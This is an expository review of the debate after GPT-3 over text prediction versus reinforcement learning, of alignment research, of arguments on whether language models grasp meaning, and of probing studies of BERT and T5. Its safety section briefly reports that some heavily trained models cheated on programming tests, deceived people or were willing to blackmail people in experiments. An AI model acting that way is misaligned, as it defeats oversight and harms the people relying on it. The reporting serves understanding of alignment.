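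GPT-3 was good evidence for the first two points, since one network did dozens of tasks and its loss fell predictably. It was weaker evidence for the third, because it often needed solved examples as well as an instruction. GPT-3 also did not show that a text predictor could act on a plan over many steps. Irpan noticed this, and guessed that giving such a model intentions by changing its training objective would be much harder than it sounded.

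### Doubts about text prediction

Others drew a different lesson from the comparison with Deep Blue. Many people had once assumed that a machine would need general intelligence to play superhuman chess, and chess programs proved them wrong. In a 2020 discussion among AI safety researchers, one argued that GPT-3 was similar but weaker evidence about language. If GPT-3 could write so well without being able to reason, perhaps predicting text did not require much reasoning, and a larger model would not learn to reason either. On this view, developers would need to train models in a richer environment than text.

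Another researcher replied that the transformer might be at fault, in which case a better kind of network could learn to reason from the same text. A third thought it was too early to say that larger transformers would not reason. The disagreement affected what researchers should work on next, such as building new environments, inventing new networks, or scaling up transformers.

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that language models now carry out research projects and are starting to push the boundaries of science. But OpenAI trained these models further with reinforcement learning, so their success does not establish that prediction alone would have been enough.

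At least one early convert, who had been persuaded by GPT-3 and Gwern's essay, later changed their mind. In a 2021 comment, they recalled doing so after reading about model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict how its environment will respond to its actions and uses the predictions to plan. DeepMind's MuZero learned board games this way without being given their rules, and in 2021 a descendant called EfficientZero reached human-level scores on a set of Atari games after about two hours of play on each. The commenter thought such agents were more likely to become general AI than a larger text predictor, since text prediction does not train a system to choose actions. They kept a weak belief that transformers could also become general AI, but by a longer and harder path.

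### DeepMind's case for reward

DeepMind researchers defended reinforcement learning a year after GPT-3. In "Reward is Enough" (2021), David Silver and three colleagues argued that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. A squirrel, for example, uses perception, memory, planning and some knowledge of other squirrels to get food all year round. The researchers thought language could also develop because it helps an agent gain reward. They acknowledged language models' achievements but doubted that prediction would produce everything people do with language, since people use it to achieve their goals. In 2025, one of the four, Richard Sutton, was still criticising language models as a route to general AI.

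Their argument has the same weakness that Gwern had seen in the argument for prediction. It describes what an agent would need to get the highest possible reward, but not how much experience a real agent would take to learn it. Animals that respond to rewards also start with what evolution has built into them over hundreds of millions of years.

In July 2021 DeepMind presented agents that gave this argument practical support. The agents trained in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world in which a program generated new landscapes and games. DeepMind's earlier agents had each learned a single game, but one XLand agent could play many, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that it had not seen in training. The agents played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. The final generation made some progress on every game the program generated for testing, except for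 a handful that even a person could not have played successfully.

The agents seemed to have learned general habits such as experimenting. If they did not know how to reach a goal, they moved objects around until something worked, and then stopped. But they had never been trained in worlds where an agent could get stuck, and in a test with a chasm they fell in and stayed there. They could build one ramp but failed at tasks that required several, and they could not lead another player to a chosen floor.

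One reader called XLand the GPT-1 of agents and expected the equivalent of GPT-3 within two more papers. Others pointed out that the laws of physics were the same in every world, and that the goals were combinations of simple conditions, such as one object being near another. The agent received its goals in a formal code, so it did not have to understand English. By outside estimates, the network had only 3.5 million parameters and its training took 7.8 × 10²² operations, about as many as OpenAI Five and a quarter as many as GPT-3. The agent was much more general than OpenAI Five, which played Dota, but only within XLand. When companies later released general-purpose agents, they built them on language models.

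### How laboratories changed

OpenAI changed its mind first, although it committed to scale before it committed to language. Pachocki dates the company's conviction about scale to around 2017, after several projects had improved consistently with more computation. He lists self-play, robotics and language modelling with recurrent networks, and calls the last of these the most notable "in retrospect". He was recalling this nine years later, but his account fits what OpenAI was doing at the time, since in 2018 it was still using far more computation for Dota than for GPT-1.

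In February 2020, three months before GPT-3, MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI had a secret project to train one system on text, images and other data with massive computing resources. People familiar with the plan said OpenAI's leaders considered this the most promising way to reach general AI. News emerged in 2021 that OpenAI had closed its robotics team. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led the team, explained that the company made faster progress in areas where data was plentiful.

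Gwern concluded that DeepMind had the staff, and Google's money and hardware, to build GPT-3 first, but lacked the conviction. He cited an estimate that GPT-3 took only about twice as much computation as AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of 2017. By his account, DeepMind lacked conviction because it held what he called the weak scaling hypothesis, and expected to reproduce the abilities of a mammal's brain one module at a time, finding the right algorithm for each before scaling it up. OpenAI had less money and fewer people, so it had less to lose by betting on a single idea.

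This is an outsider's interpretation, and DeepMind's projects only partly support it. In October 2020, GPT-3 was the only comparable model Gwern could find with more than 17 billion parameters. But DeepMind published Gopher in December 2021 and Chinchilla three months later. In May 2022 it presented Gato, a single transformer that could caption images, hold a simple conversation, play Atari games and control a robot arm. So DeepMind was building large language models while its researchers were publishing XLand and "Reward is Enough". It seems to have added a second route without abandoning the first. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and the combined group developed the Gemini models.

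Gwern had also thought it unlikely that GPT-3 would change many organisations' research philosophies, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". That view was reasonable given the first few months, but it proved wrong within three years.

### Surveys of researchers

Academics had mixed reactions to GPT-2 and GPT-3. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus granted that GPT-2 wrote with remarkable fluency but denied that this made it intelligent. Gwern later complained that researchers showed little interest in GPT-3, but NeurIPS gave the GPT-3 paper a best-paper award in December 2020.

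Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed language researchers in mid-2022. Only 17% of those who published regularly in the field agreed that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in it. Respondents had guessed that 47% would agree, so they greatly overestimated how common this belief was. However, 57% agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards general AI, so many researchers evidently saw the models as important progress but thought that scale would not be enough.

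Katja Grace and colleagues asked a wider group of AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They combined the answers to estimate the year when the chance would reach 50%.

| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

The survey estimate moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, a period that included AlphaZero, GPT-2 and GPT-3. It then moved by 13 years in a little over a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, between the last two surveys. Most AI researchers therefore probably changed their expectations substantially only after ChatGPT, about three years later than Gwern and Irpan did.

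The dates themselves are less reliable than the change in them. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave a combined answer of 2116 when asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, although the two questions sound almost equivalent. These surveys covered when general AI would arrive, but not whether text prediction or reinforcement learning would produce it. The question about steps towards general AI mentioned both kinds of model together. Evidence about the route researchers expected therefore comes mainly from individual statements and from what laboratories chose to build.

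### What changed in safety research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. In a December 2022 post, Jan Leike, then a leader of this research at OpenAI, described how his field had changed. He recalled that a few years earlier, the path to general AI had seemed to be reinforcement learning from scratch in many games and multi-agent environments. Agents trained this way would have learned to maximise simple scores and known little about human values. Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism* reproduces the post. In an interview the next year, Leike gave Universe as his example of what people had expected.

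The main difficulty with such agents was writing down what people want. If engineers reward a household robot for each dirty plate it washes, the robot can get more reward by dirtying clean plates. The engineers then have to write a rule against that, and another against the next loophole. The robot doesn't learn that people want a clean kitchen, because its training doesn't require it to. A language model is trained on a lot of text about kitchens and what annoys people, so its developers can try simply asking for a clean kitchen.

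*Implications of GPT-2*, an early post in response to the model, proposed that if a later version could write one side of a conversation well enough to pass the Turing test, developers could have it imitate many AI safety researchers working together on the alignment problem. The post welcomed language models as a possible route to superintelligence that would not automatically be a "utility maximizer", an agent that pursues a single measure of success without limit. But a model that can fool a judge in conversation might still be unable to do original research, and GPT-2 was nowhere near passing the Turing test.

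Four years later, *My path to prosaic alignment and open questions* (2023) argued more broadly that many problems in the early literature arose because people assumed a machine could take instructions only as code or mathematics. It argued that this part of the problem was solved, now that machines could interpret ordinary language sensibly. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on people's examples and judgements, was practical evidence. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Leike said it had worked much better than he had hoped. A model that could already interpret what people meant needed relatively little training to respond accordingly.

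### Simulated characters and real goals

A model trained only to imitate writing raised the new question of whether it had goals of its own. In "Simulators" (2022), a writer known as Janus compared GPT-3 to the laws of physics, which govern everything a person does but do not share the person's aims. Similarly, a language model can write as a kind doctor or a murderer without being either. On this view, it makes more sense to ask which characters the model is simulating than what the model itself wants.

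Gwern preferred to think of the model as an agent that plays roles. He argued that a sufficiently accurate simulation of an agent is an agent, whatever we call the system. In Google's SayCan project, for example, a language model helped a robot plan how to fetch a can of Coke, and the robot often succeeded. The two descriptions agree on most of what such systems do but differ on where a danger would come from, since a simulator with no goals could still produce a character that has harmful goals and is connected to real tools. Gwern's point seems more important in practice, because developers began connecting GPT-3 to web browsers almost as soon as they had access to it.

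Parts of the AI safety community never accepted that language models were the route to general AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety, doubted that a GPT-like design would scale to superintelligence without changes that let it deliberate. In 2023 he still expected current methods to fall short of general AI, though he thought the money flowing into AI might pay for discovering others. Quintin Pope, in *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, was more optimistic both that current methods could scale and that people could align the resulting systems.

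The main objection to the new optimism, whichever method wins, is that a model can understand what people want without acting on it. A swindler, for example, may understand a customer's wishes perfectly well. Pretraining text describes both honesty and fraud, and a model learns to predict both. Leike, who had by then moved to Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that it would be fairly easy to make an evil version of the company's model Claude that was just as capable. If he is right, comprehension makes a model easier to direct, whether toward good goals or bad ones.

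The objection became more pressing once developers added much more reinforcement learning. Leike wrote that this had made him nervous in early 2025, because several heavily trained models cheated on programming tests, deceived people or were willing to blackmail them in experiments. Simple corrections then worked better than he had feared, and by the end of that year automated tests found much less misbehaviour. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, by another Anthropic researcher, also rated most current language models fairly well aligned. Leike warned that his methods might not work once people could no longer read and understand what the models did.

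Pretraining still matters to how developers try to solve the problem. Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution, and Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* points out that such principles can guide a model only if it already understands words like "helpful" and "harmless". According to Pachocki, this approach can fail when a model starts with the right kind of thoughts from pretraining but then learns under pressure to achieve very hard objectives. The model may keep reasoning in the same well-meaning terms but bend them to justify whatever achieves the goal.

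## The dispute over whether text alone can teach meaning (2020 to 2026)

Researchers who hoped they could just ask a model for a clean kitchen assumed that it had learned from text what "clean" and "kitchen" mean. Some linguists and philosophers think no amount of text could teach a model what words mean. Better test scores have not settled the dispute, because many critics take "understanding" to mean grasping meaning, and they think a system could answer well without doing that.

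### The Chinese room and the dictionary

The philosopher John Searle published the Chinese room thought experiment in 1980. He imagined someone who cannot read Chinese in a room with a book of rules for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in written questions, and the person follows the rules to pass back fluent answers without understanding any of them. Searle concluded that following rules for symbols is not enough for understanding, in a person or a computer. A common reply is that the person and the rule book together understand Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the book and still not know what any symbol meant.

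In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described a related difficulty, the symbol grounding problem. In his example, someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, and every definition leads to more unfamiliar symbols. At some point the symbols have to connect to something other than symbols, such as objects the learner can see and handle.

Harnad's argument allows a machine to understand language if it has the right connections to the world. Searle's rules out more machines, because he thought even adding a camera to the Chinese room would not produce understanding, since its signals would reach the person inside as more symbols.

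### The octopus argument

The best-known argument against language models grew out of a long Twitter discussion in 2018, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

By form they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve, for instance to get somebody to open a window. Intents concern something outside language, although it may be abstract or imaginary. Meaning is then a relation

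M ⊆ E × I

that contains every pair (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is an intent that people can use e to convey. To understand e is to work out i from it. Expressions also have a conventional meaning, which stays the same wherever people use them. "Open the window!" has one conventional meaning, but a speaker may want fresh air or may want to let out a wasp. The listener starts from the conventional meaning and uses knowledge of the situation to infer the rest. Bender and Koller argue that text alone teaches neither the conventional meanings nor the intents.

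In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus can manage small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that after similarly worded messages. The reply satisfies A only because A assumes it came from someone who understood. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears and sticks, so it cannot help. When Bender and Koller tried a similar plea on GPT-2, it replied, "You're not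 going to get away with this!"

They also imagined training a language model on all the Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, with no record of what the programs do when they run, and then asking it to execute one. They agreed that this test seems unfair because the training data lacks what the model would need, and argued that the same is true of English text.

The argument has three premises:

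1. Meaning is a relation between language and something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contains only form.
3. A system cannot learn a relation from data that contains only one side of it.

If all three are true, a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, and more text will not help.

Bender and Koller's conclusion is fairly narrow, since they accept that models such as BERT learn a useful "reflection" of meaning. They also accept that a reading comprehension dataset supplies more than form, because it marks which answer belongs to which question. Code on GitHub also includes tests that pair inputs with the correct outputs. Bender and Koller thought a learner could use these tests only if its developers had equipped it to recognise them. That seems doubtful, because GPT-2 had learned from ordinary web pages what kind of text follows "TL;DR:", though nobody had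 equipped it to recognise summaries.

Searle assumed that the room's answers would be perfect, but Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They reasoned that people always have new things to talk about, so the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies. But a system can also learn general rules, as GPT-3 apparently did for addition. The octopus also has much less to learn from than a language model. It has read only two people's messages, while a model's training text describes bears, sticks and weapons at length.

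Millière and Buckner (2026) report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that current models reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests. This does not strictly refute the prediction about behaviour, because a longer test might reveal failures that a short one misses, and developers train chatbots on more than plain text. Still, that prediction now looks like the weakest part of the argument.

### Stochastic parrots

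In 2021 Bender and three co-authors published a paper on the dangers of ever larger language models. Its title called them "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) sums up a stochastic parrot as a system that joins linguistic forms together by probability, without reference to meaning.

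Language models mostly do not repeat their training text, though the phrase is often taken to mean that they do. Millière and Buckner cite studies in which models had memorised some passages word for word but also produced text that did not occur in their training data. They use the term "redescription fallacy" for the common error of concluding, from the fact that a model was trained to predict tokens, that it does nothing else. OpenAI's 2017 review model, for instance, was trained only to predict characters, but one of its units tracked the reviewer's opinion.

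The separate claim that the output has no meaning depends on the premises of the octopus argument, each of which has been disputed.

### Does meaning depend on reference?

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the premise that meaning is a relation to something outside language. People understand "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", although they can point to neither. Even an ordinary term like "postage stamp" does not seem to get its meaning from the objects it refers to. We can imagine stamps that are made of clear glass, are too small to see, or sprout wings and fly the letter to its destination. Nobody has considered every possible stamp in advance, but everyone who knows the term can recognise these as stamps.

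Piantadosi and Hill think meaning comes mainly from the role a concept plays among other concepts. A stamp, for example, is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. When credit cards appeared, people knew immediately that they could buy stamps with them, because the change in the concept of payment carried over to the concept of a stamp. Similarly, most people who use f = ma could not say what force and mass ultimately are, but they know how the two relate to acceleration.

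On this view, a model that has learned how stamps relate to letters, payment and delivery has part of the meaning of "stamp". Reference is another part, which matters for some concepts but not others. The octopus lacks some of the meaning of "coconut", including what a coconut looks like, but the word can still mean something to it, just as "water" meant something to people who did not know that water is H₂O.

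This objection works well against the theory that a word means the object it stands for, but less well against Bender and Koller, who explicitly allowed communicative intents to be about abstract or hypothetical worlds. A speaker can intend to talk about a perpetual motion machine even though none exists.

Millière and Buckner list several problems with explaining meaning by conceptual role. If a concept's meaning depends on the whole network of concepts, a change to any part of the network could change every meaning. Two people who disagreed about whether credit cards can buy stamps would then mean different things by "stamp". Relations between concepts are also hard to translate into the conditions under which a sentence is true. The philosopher Ned Block, who developed a leading version of the theory, also required conceptual roles to connect what a system senses with what it does, and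 a text-only model doesn't sense or act in the usual way.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) makes a similar point about inferentialism, the theory that a word's meaning is its role in inferences. Even on that theory, a statement such as "this is a cat" has to link what a speaker perceives to the rest of the language. The role-based reply is therefore a good reason to think that text teaches a large part of meaning, but a weaker reason to think it teaches all of it.

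### Can a model borrow reference from people?

In 2024 Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, one of the designers of the HANS test, gave another reply. They accepted that reference matters but denied that the training data is only form. They argued that people have used the words in that data to refer to things, and that a model's own words can refer because of that history.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) retell an example before criticising it. Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. She reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Her only belief about Peano is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem. But she has still said something about Peano, since she took the name from people who used it for him. By the same reasoning, a language model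 that takes the name from people's writing may also be able to say something about Peano.

The reply relies on Saul Kripke's theory that names pass from speaker to speaker in a chain that starts when someone gives the name. But Kripke added that the person who receives a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person who passed it on. Someone who hears about Napoleon and decides to call a pet aardvark "Napoleon" has broken the chain.

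Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models' output has no literal meaning because the models cannot have the intentions that meaning requires. They give the example "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Most readers would take "she" to be Maya. But if Sita can see distant things only with her glasses on, "she" may well be Sita. On their view, the speaker's intention determines whom "she" refers to, so nothing determines it if a model produces these sentences without an intention. They think the same is true of every word, because any string of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages.

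Part of their case depends on a mistake about how the models work. They write that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether it means an animal or sports equipment, so the vector cannot determine which is meant. This is true only of the vector that enters the first layer. In a transformer, attention then adds information from the surrounding words, so the two uses get different vectors. A model could therefore have an internal state that favours one reading of "she" and influences what it writes next.

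It is harder to say whether such a state is an intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only a link from internal representations of the right kind to behaviour, so the intention need not be conscious. Their conclusion therefore depends partly on what a model's internal states represent. They think these states represent only tokens and their statistics, but a model's training alone cannot establish this.

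Other philosophers drop or replace Kripke's condition. Millière and Buckner describe one proposal that a model's design can replace the intention Kripke requires, because developers build models to continue past usage. Another proposal is that mechanical repetition is enough to pass a name on. Neither easily explains how a model could coin a new name, such as one for part of a picture it has just drawn with typed characters, because there is no earlier usage to inherit.

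If the reply succeeds, inherited reference makes a model's sentences about the world, but it does not show that the model understands them. The name "Peano" in a printed encyclopedia refers to Peano, even though the encyclopedia understands nothing.

### Can text reveal the world behind it?

The remaining premise is that a system cannot learn a relation from data that contains only one side of it. Both camps describe text as a projection, but they disagree about what a learner could recover from it. Bender and Koller call the messages between the islands a projection of the speakers' intents, and think it is hopeless to reconstruct the intents from the messages alone. Piantadosi and Hill call text a "low-dimensional projection" of how people use concepts, and think a learner could recover some of the original.

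They compare this to inferring a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements, which is possible because gravity causes those movements. They also cite a 1980 physics result showing that a record of just one of a system's changing quantities over time is sometimes enough to reconstruct the geometry of the whole system's behaviour. This does not prove that text contains enough information about the world, but it does show that we cannot rule this out merely because text is much simpler than the world that produced it.

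Compass directions illustrate how much text alone could reveal. A model might learn from text that north is opposite south and that east is on the right of someone facing north. These statements would still be true if "north" and "south" traded places and "east" and "west" did too, so the relations among the four words do not determine which way north is. Other sentences help, such as that the sun rises in the east, but they connect the directions only to more words. Seeing one sunrise would then be enough to identify all four directions.

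This suggests that the premise is partly right. Text alone may leave some links between words and the world undetermined, but it can teach enough structure that very little contact with the world is needed to settle them. Van Duijn and colleagues review experiments on direction and colour words that indicate models learn such structure. Ellie Pavlick, another designer of HANS, argued in 2023 that thought experiments cannot settle the question and that researchers should examine the models' representations.

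### What language researchers believed in 2022

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked people in natural language processing (NLP), the study of language by computer, whether language models understand language. Respondents split almost exactly in half. The same survey, published as *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), found little support for the idea that scale would be enough.

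Van Duijn and colleagues report that respondents split about evenly on whether training on text alone could give a model some non-trivial understanding of language. The claim was fairly weak. Someone who thought that GPT-3 understood nothing could still agree, because the statement was about what such a model could do, and respondents did not have to say which sense of understanding they had in mind. The survey took place half a year before ChatGPT appeared, so it is poor evidence of what researchers think now.

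Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute reviewed the debate the following year. They suggested that the question might have no single answer and that language models force researchers to distinguish different kinds of understanding.

### The dispute among linguists

Linguists have also argued about whether language models can teach them anything about human language. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reject two extreme answers. One is that the models are as irrelevant to linguistics as submarines are to the study of fish. The other is that their success has made linguistic theory obsolete.

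Much of Futrell and Mahowald's evidence concerns grammar. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to agree with "keys", not the nearer noun "cabinet", and GPT-2 nearly always gets such sentences right. Futrell and Mahowald compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" in the same sentence, because the probability of a whole sentence is a poor guide to whether it is grammatical. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The first is about 64 times as probable because its words are more common.

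The journal published their article together with commentaries from other researchers. Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) call the models "useless for linguistics" in *Large language models are not about natural language*. They argue that human language comes from a system in the mind that builds hierarchical structures of thought, which determine meaning. In their view, a language model only analyses strings of words. Children also learn language from far less input than models do.

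Their most testable argument is about impossible languages, which are invented with rules that no human language uses, such as rules based on a word's position in the sentence. A model that learned these as easily as English would lack the constraints that apparently guide children. Futrell and Mahowald cite their own experiments, in which models learned English better than several impossible variants. Bolhuis and colleagues reply that the difference was largest for text in which the words of each sentence were randomly shuffled, which is not a language. They also cite later studies in which models learned reversed English about as well as normal English.

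Better experiments could settle this factual dispute, but the result would bear more on how children learn than on whether models understand. A system that could learn backward English as easily as normal English would be a poor model of a child, but it might still understand normal English. Their comparison of the brain's 20 watts with a data centre's 70 megawatts also has little bearing on understanding, because a system's energy use is weak evidence of what it has learned.

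On the other side of the dispute, Gary Lupyan's commentary *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) argues that competent use is what counts. Some critics had objected that ChatGPT could not draw a sentence's structure the way a particular linguistic theory requires. Lupyan replies that his five-year-old can't do this either and is still a highly competent speaker. This answers that objection well, but it would not persuade Searle, who accepted that his Chinese room used the language competently.

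In *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, Andrei Popescu-Belis (2026) concludes that language technology has not much deepened our understanding of how human minds process language, despite producing impressive chatbots. This more modest position is compatible with much of what both sides say.

### Facts and the word "understand"

Experiments can determine whether a model can answer every question about Anna's key and whether an internal state tracks where the key is. But two people could agree on both answers and still disagree about whether the model understands the word "key".

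Bender and Koller's disagreement with Piantadosi and Hill is partly about words, as van Duijn and colleagues also think. Both pairs agree that the octopus could not pick out a coconut. Bender and Koller conclude that it has not learned the meaning of the word, while Piantadosi and Hill conclude that it has learned part of it. But the two sides also have different theories of what gives human words their meaning, and at least one of those theories must be wrong or incomplete.

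The choice of word also has practical effects. A patient who is told that a chatbot "understands" medical instructions may expect it to handle an unusual case as a nurse would, but its behaviour in familiar cases may not justify that expectation.

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, complains that the debate has run for years without a criterion by which either side could lose, and proposes one. The criterion treats a model's probabilities as prices for bets. Suppose a model gives a statement a probability of 70% when asked in one format and 50% when asked in another. A bet that pays 1 if the statement is true then has two prices, so a trader can buy it for 0.50, sell it for 0.70, and make 0.20 whether or not the statement is true. By this criterion, the less guaranteed profit traders can make from logically related statements, the better the model understands the words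 in them. In models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, such bets yielded up to 0.15 per unit staked.

Daniel Dragonevskiy also proved that a perfect text predictor can fail this test. If half the training text comes from authors who assert a claim and half from authors who deny it, and the two groups write in different styles, then the style of a question is evidence about which group is writing. The predictor will give the claim a higher probability in one style than in the other, which is correct as a prediction of text. But someone who understood the claim and had a single view of it would not change their mind because of the style of the question.

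The proposal makes one sense of understanding measurable, but it will not end the dispute. It builds on the idea that meaning comes from inferences, which Bender and Koller would not accept. A model can also be consistent but wrong. Some of the 7-billion-parameter models that did well after special training were nearly certain of most of their answers, so part of their consistency came from overconfidence.

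### What images and actions change

The octopus argument is about systems that learn only from text, and many current models also learn from images. Bender and Koller agree that a model could learn meaning from text combined with other data, to the extent that the data reflects what speakers intend. In one of their examples, a model has English text and a large collection of photographs, but nothing to indicate which words go with which pictures. They think it would still not learn what the words refer to. Captions supply that link. Piantadosi and Hill expect images to enrich a model's concepts, and cite studies in which models trained on more than text matched human judgements better.

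Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's internal states to be about the world. On their account, a state is about the world only if training selected it for tracking the world. Next-token training rewards a model for matching text, whether or not the text is true. Fine-tuning on human judgements can reward factual accuracy, so it might connect a model's internal states to the world even if the model never processes a picture. A weakness of this idea is that human judges reward what seems accurate to them, which is not always true.

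Actions could connect words to things more directly. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a model that deletes a file and then cannot open it. The model's use of the words "file" and "delete" has consequences, and it can act on the things they refer to, which the octopus could never do with coconuts. But most of the feedback is more text, and it changes the model's weights only if developers use the record of these actions for further training. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether acting in this way changes how a model represents the words.

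## What experiments on the models' inner workings show (2019 to 2026)

In 2023 Ellie Pavlick argued that researchers should examine what language models represent, which she and others had already been doing for several years. Their experiments can test comprehension as representation, which requires that something inside the model stands for the situation in a text and affects what the model writes. The experiments cannot settle what gives a word its meaning.

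### Probes and interventions

In a transformer, each layer produces a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers for every token. Researchers can probe these vectors much as OpenAI probed its review model in 2017. Suppose a model reads thousands of stories like the one about Anna's key. Researchers label each story with the key's final location and train a simple classifier, the probe, to predict that location from the vector for "key". If the probe also predicts the location correctly for new stories, the vector must contain information about where the key is.

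The vectors also carry information about the words of the story, so a powerful probe might compute the answer itself. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes and repeat the test on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If a probe does much better on the trained network, it is probably detecting something the network learned in training.

To test whether the network also uses the information, researchers change it, as OpenAI did with the sentiment neuron. They leave the story unchanged but alter the vector for "key" until the probe's output changes from the shelf to the drawer. If the model then writes that the key is in the drawer, the altered information must have affected its choice of words.

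### Grammar inside BERT

The sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food" contains the words "the store was out of food", but it means that the chef had no food. Linguists represent how the words relate with a parse tree, in which "was" is closer to "chef" than to "store". John Hewitt used this example in the Stanford NLP Group's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* to explain why grammar helps prediction. The next sentence is more likely to be about the chef stocking up and returning to the restaurant than about the chef looking for another store.

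Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for entire parse trees in the vectors of ELMo and BERT. Their probe was a single matrix B, which they trained so that for any two words i and j in a sentence

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between i and j in the tree

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the vectors for the two words. The same matrix had to work for every sentence. Hewitt and Manning then rebuilt each tree by connecting the words with the shortest possible set of links.

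| Source of the tree | Correct links |
|---|---|
| Linking each word to the next one | 48.9% |
| Network with random weights | 59.8% |
| ELMo | 77.0% |
| BERT, smaller version | 79.8% |
| BERT, larger version | 82.5% |

Neither model had been trained on parse trees. The information was also compact, since the probe did no better with more than 64 to 128 dimensions, although each vector in BERT's larger version has 1,024.

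Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, studied at which of BERT's layers different kinds of information become available. They trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and measured how much each layer improved the score. Parts of speech became available first, followed by sentence structure, who did what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. Older language software carried out these steps in much the same order because its programmers arranged them that way.

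The order holds only on average. In a sentence saying that a baseball player "smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes at first classified "Toronto" as a city. In later layers, after identifying Toronto as the one that was beaten, they reclassified it as an organisation, the team. Tenney and colleagues also found that the probes could classify many examples from the first few layers, probably by using shallow cues, so a correct early classification doesn't necessarily mean that BERT had analysed the sentence.

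Neither study altered the vectors to see whether BERT's predictions would change. Other evidence suggests that BERT often did not use the grammatical information it encoded. According to *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), Allyson Ettinger found that BERT's predictions stayed the same when she shuffled the words, cut sentences short or removed their subjects and objects. This fits the results on HANS, where a fine-tuned BERT treated "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators" as equivalent.

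### Tracking beakers through a story

Comprehension requires keeping track of what sentences describe, as well as their grammar. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) tested whether two transformers, BART and T5, do this. Both had learned to restore damaged passages of ordinary text. The researchers fine-tuned them to predict the next instruction in short texts that first list the contents of several beakers and then give instructions to drain, pour or mix them. After the opening list, the texts never stated what any beaker contained.

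The researchers then used a linear probe, which can only add up weighted numbers, to read each beaker's final contents from the vectors. With T5, the probe was right for 75.5% of beakers, compared with 62.7% for assuming that nothing had changed. It got every beaker in a text right only 14.3% of the time. In texts from a simple adventure game with keys, doors and chests, it recovered the complete situation 53.8% of the time. These scores are low for a task most people would find easy, but well above those of the researchers' simple guessing rules.

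In the intervention, a text might begin "the first beaker has 2 green, the second beaker has 3 red" and so on.

1. One version of the text continues with an instruction to drain 2 from the first beaker, which empties it. The second beaker is still full.
2. Another version has the same beginning but continues with an instruction to drain 3 from the second beaker.
3. The researchers take the vectors for the first version and replace only those for the words "the second beaker has 3 red", using the vectors from the other version. The words are identical in both, so the vectors can differ only because of what happened later in the text.
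4. The model writes the next instruction from this mixture.

The model never read a text in which both beakers had been emptied. But if the vectors represent the beakers' current contents, the mixed vectors should represent two empty beakers, and the model should stop writing about draining, pouring from or mixing either one.

| Vectors the model used | BART left both beakers alone | T5 left both beakers alone |
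|---|---|---|
| First beaker emptied | 20.4% | 37.9% |
| Second beaker emptied | 16.1% | 29.1% |
| Mixture | 57.7% | 75.4% |

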